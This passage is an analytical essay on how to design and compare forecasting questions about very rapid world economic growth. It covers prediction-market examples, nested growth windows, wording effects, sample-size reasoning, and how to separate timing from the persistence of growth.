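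The closest natural comparison is between two Manifold markets in May 2025. Traders gave a 25 percent chance on *Will the world economy grow by more than 30% in a single year before 2035?* and a 10 percent chance on a tenfold rise in ten years, which requires average growth of 26 percent a year. The rates and deadlines are similar, and traders thought the longer period of growth was less likely. But the ten years started when the second market opened. If growth stayed at 3 percent for the first five years, it would have to average 54 percent over the next five. A tenfold rise therefore required growth to speed up almost at once or to go far above 30 percent a year.

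A better design would use windows of one, two and four years. Write Y(t) for world output in year t and M for the highest output in any year up to t − n. The n-year rule would be

Y(t) ≥ 1.3ⁿ × M,

so output would have to reach 1.3 times its earlier peak over one year, 1.69 times over two, or 2.86 times over four. With these windows, any economy that satisfies a longer rule by the deadline has also satisfied the shorter ones. A respondent who gives the four-year rule a higher probability than the one-year rule has made a mistake, and researchers could count how often that happens.

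A comparison of forecasts under different duration requirements would also have to keep the wording the same. Moll and Imas expect people to give lower growth forecasts when asked how rich the world will be in 15 years than when asked for a growth rate. They offer no data, but if they are right, describing one rule as "30 percent growth" and another as "output nearly triples" would distort the comparison. People can also easily fill in a duration that a forecast leaves out. Moll and Imas quote the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who advises "pricing in economic doublings" for the 2030s, and take this to mean growth of 100 percent a year. The quoted words don't specify how long a doubling takes, and two doublings in ten years would need only 15 percent a year.

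Asking each person about all three rules would greatly reduce the number of people needed for the test. In December 2024, the middle half of Metaculus forecasts for a four-year doubling ran from 5 to 50 percent, which suggests that individual forecasts typically differ from the average by about 30 points. Researchers who gave each group a different rule would therefore need more than 500 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point effect. If each person answered under both of the rules being compared, and the gap between the two answers typically varied by 10 points, about 30 people would be enough. But people who see the rules side by side may lower their second answer because they think they are supposed to. Randomising which rule each person sees first, and recording that answer before showing the others, would help check for this.

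Even with a fixed deadline, requiring more years of fast growth would still lower forecasts both because growth would have to start earlier and because it might not last. Suppose a forecaster sees a 26 percent chance that the first year of 30 percent growth will come by 2040, and a 30 percent chance that it will come by 2043. The forecaster also thinks there is an 80 percent chance that growth would then continue at that rate for three more years. The chance of completing four such years by 2043 is 0.8 × 26 percent, or about 21 percent, which is 9 points lower than the chance of one such year by then. The earlier start accounts for 4 of those points, and doubt about whether growth would last accounts for the other 5. Researchers could separate the two effects by also asking how likely fast growth is to continue for three more years once it has started, with no deadline.
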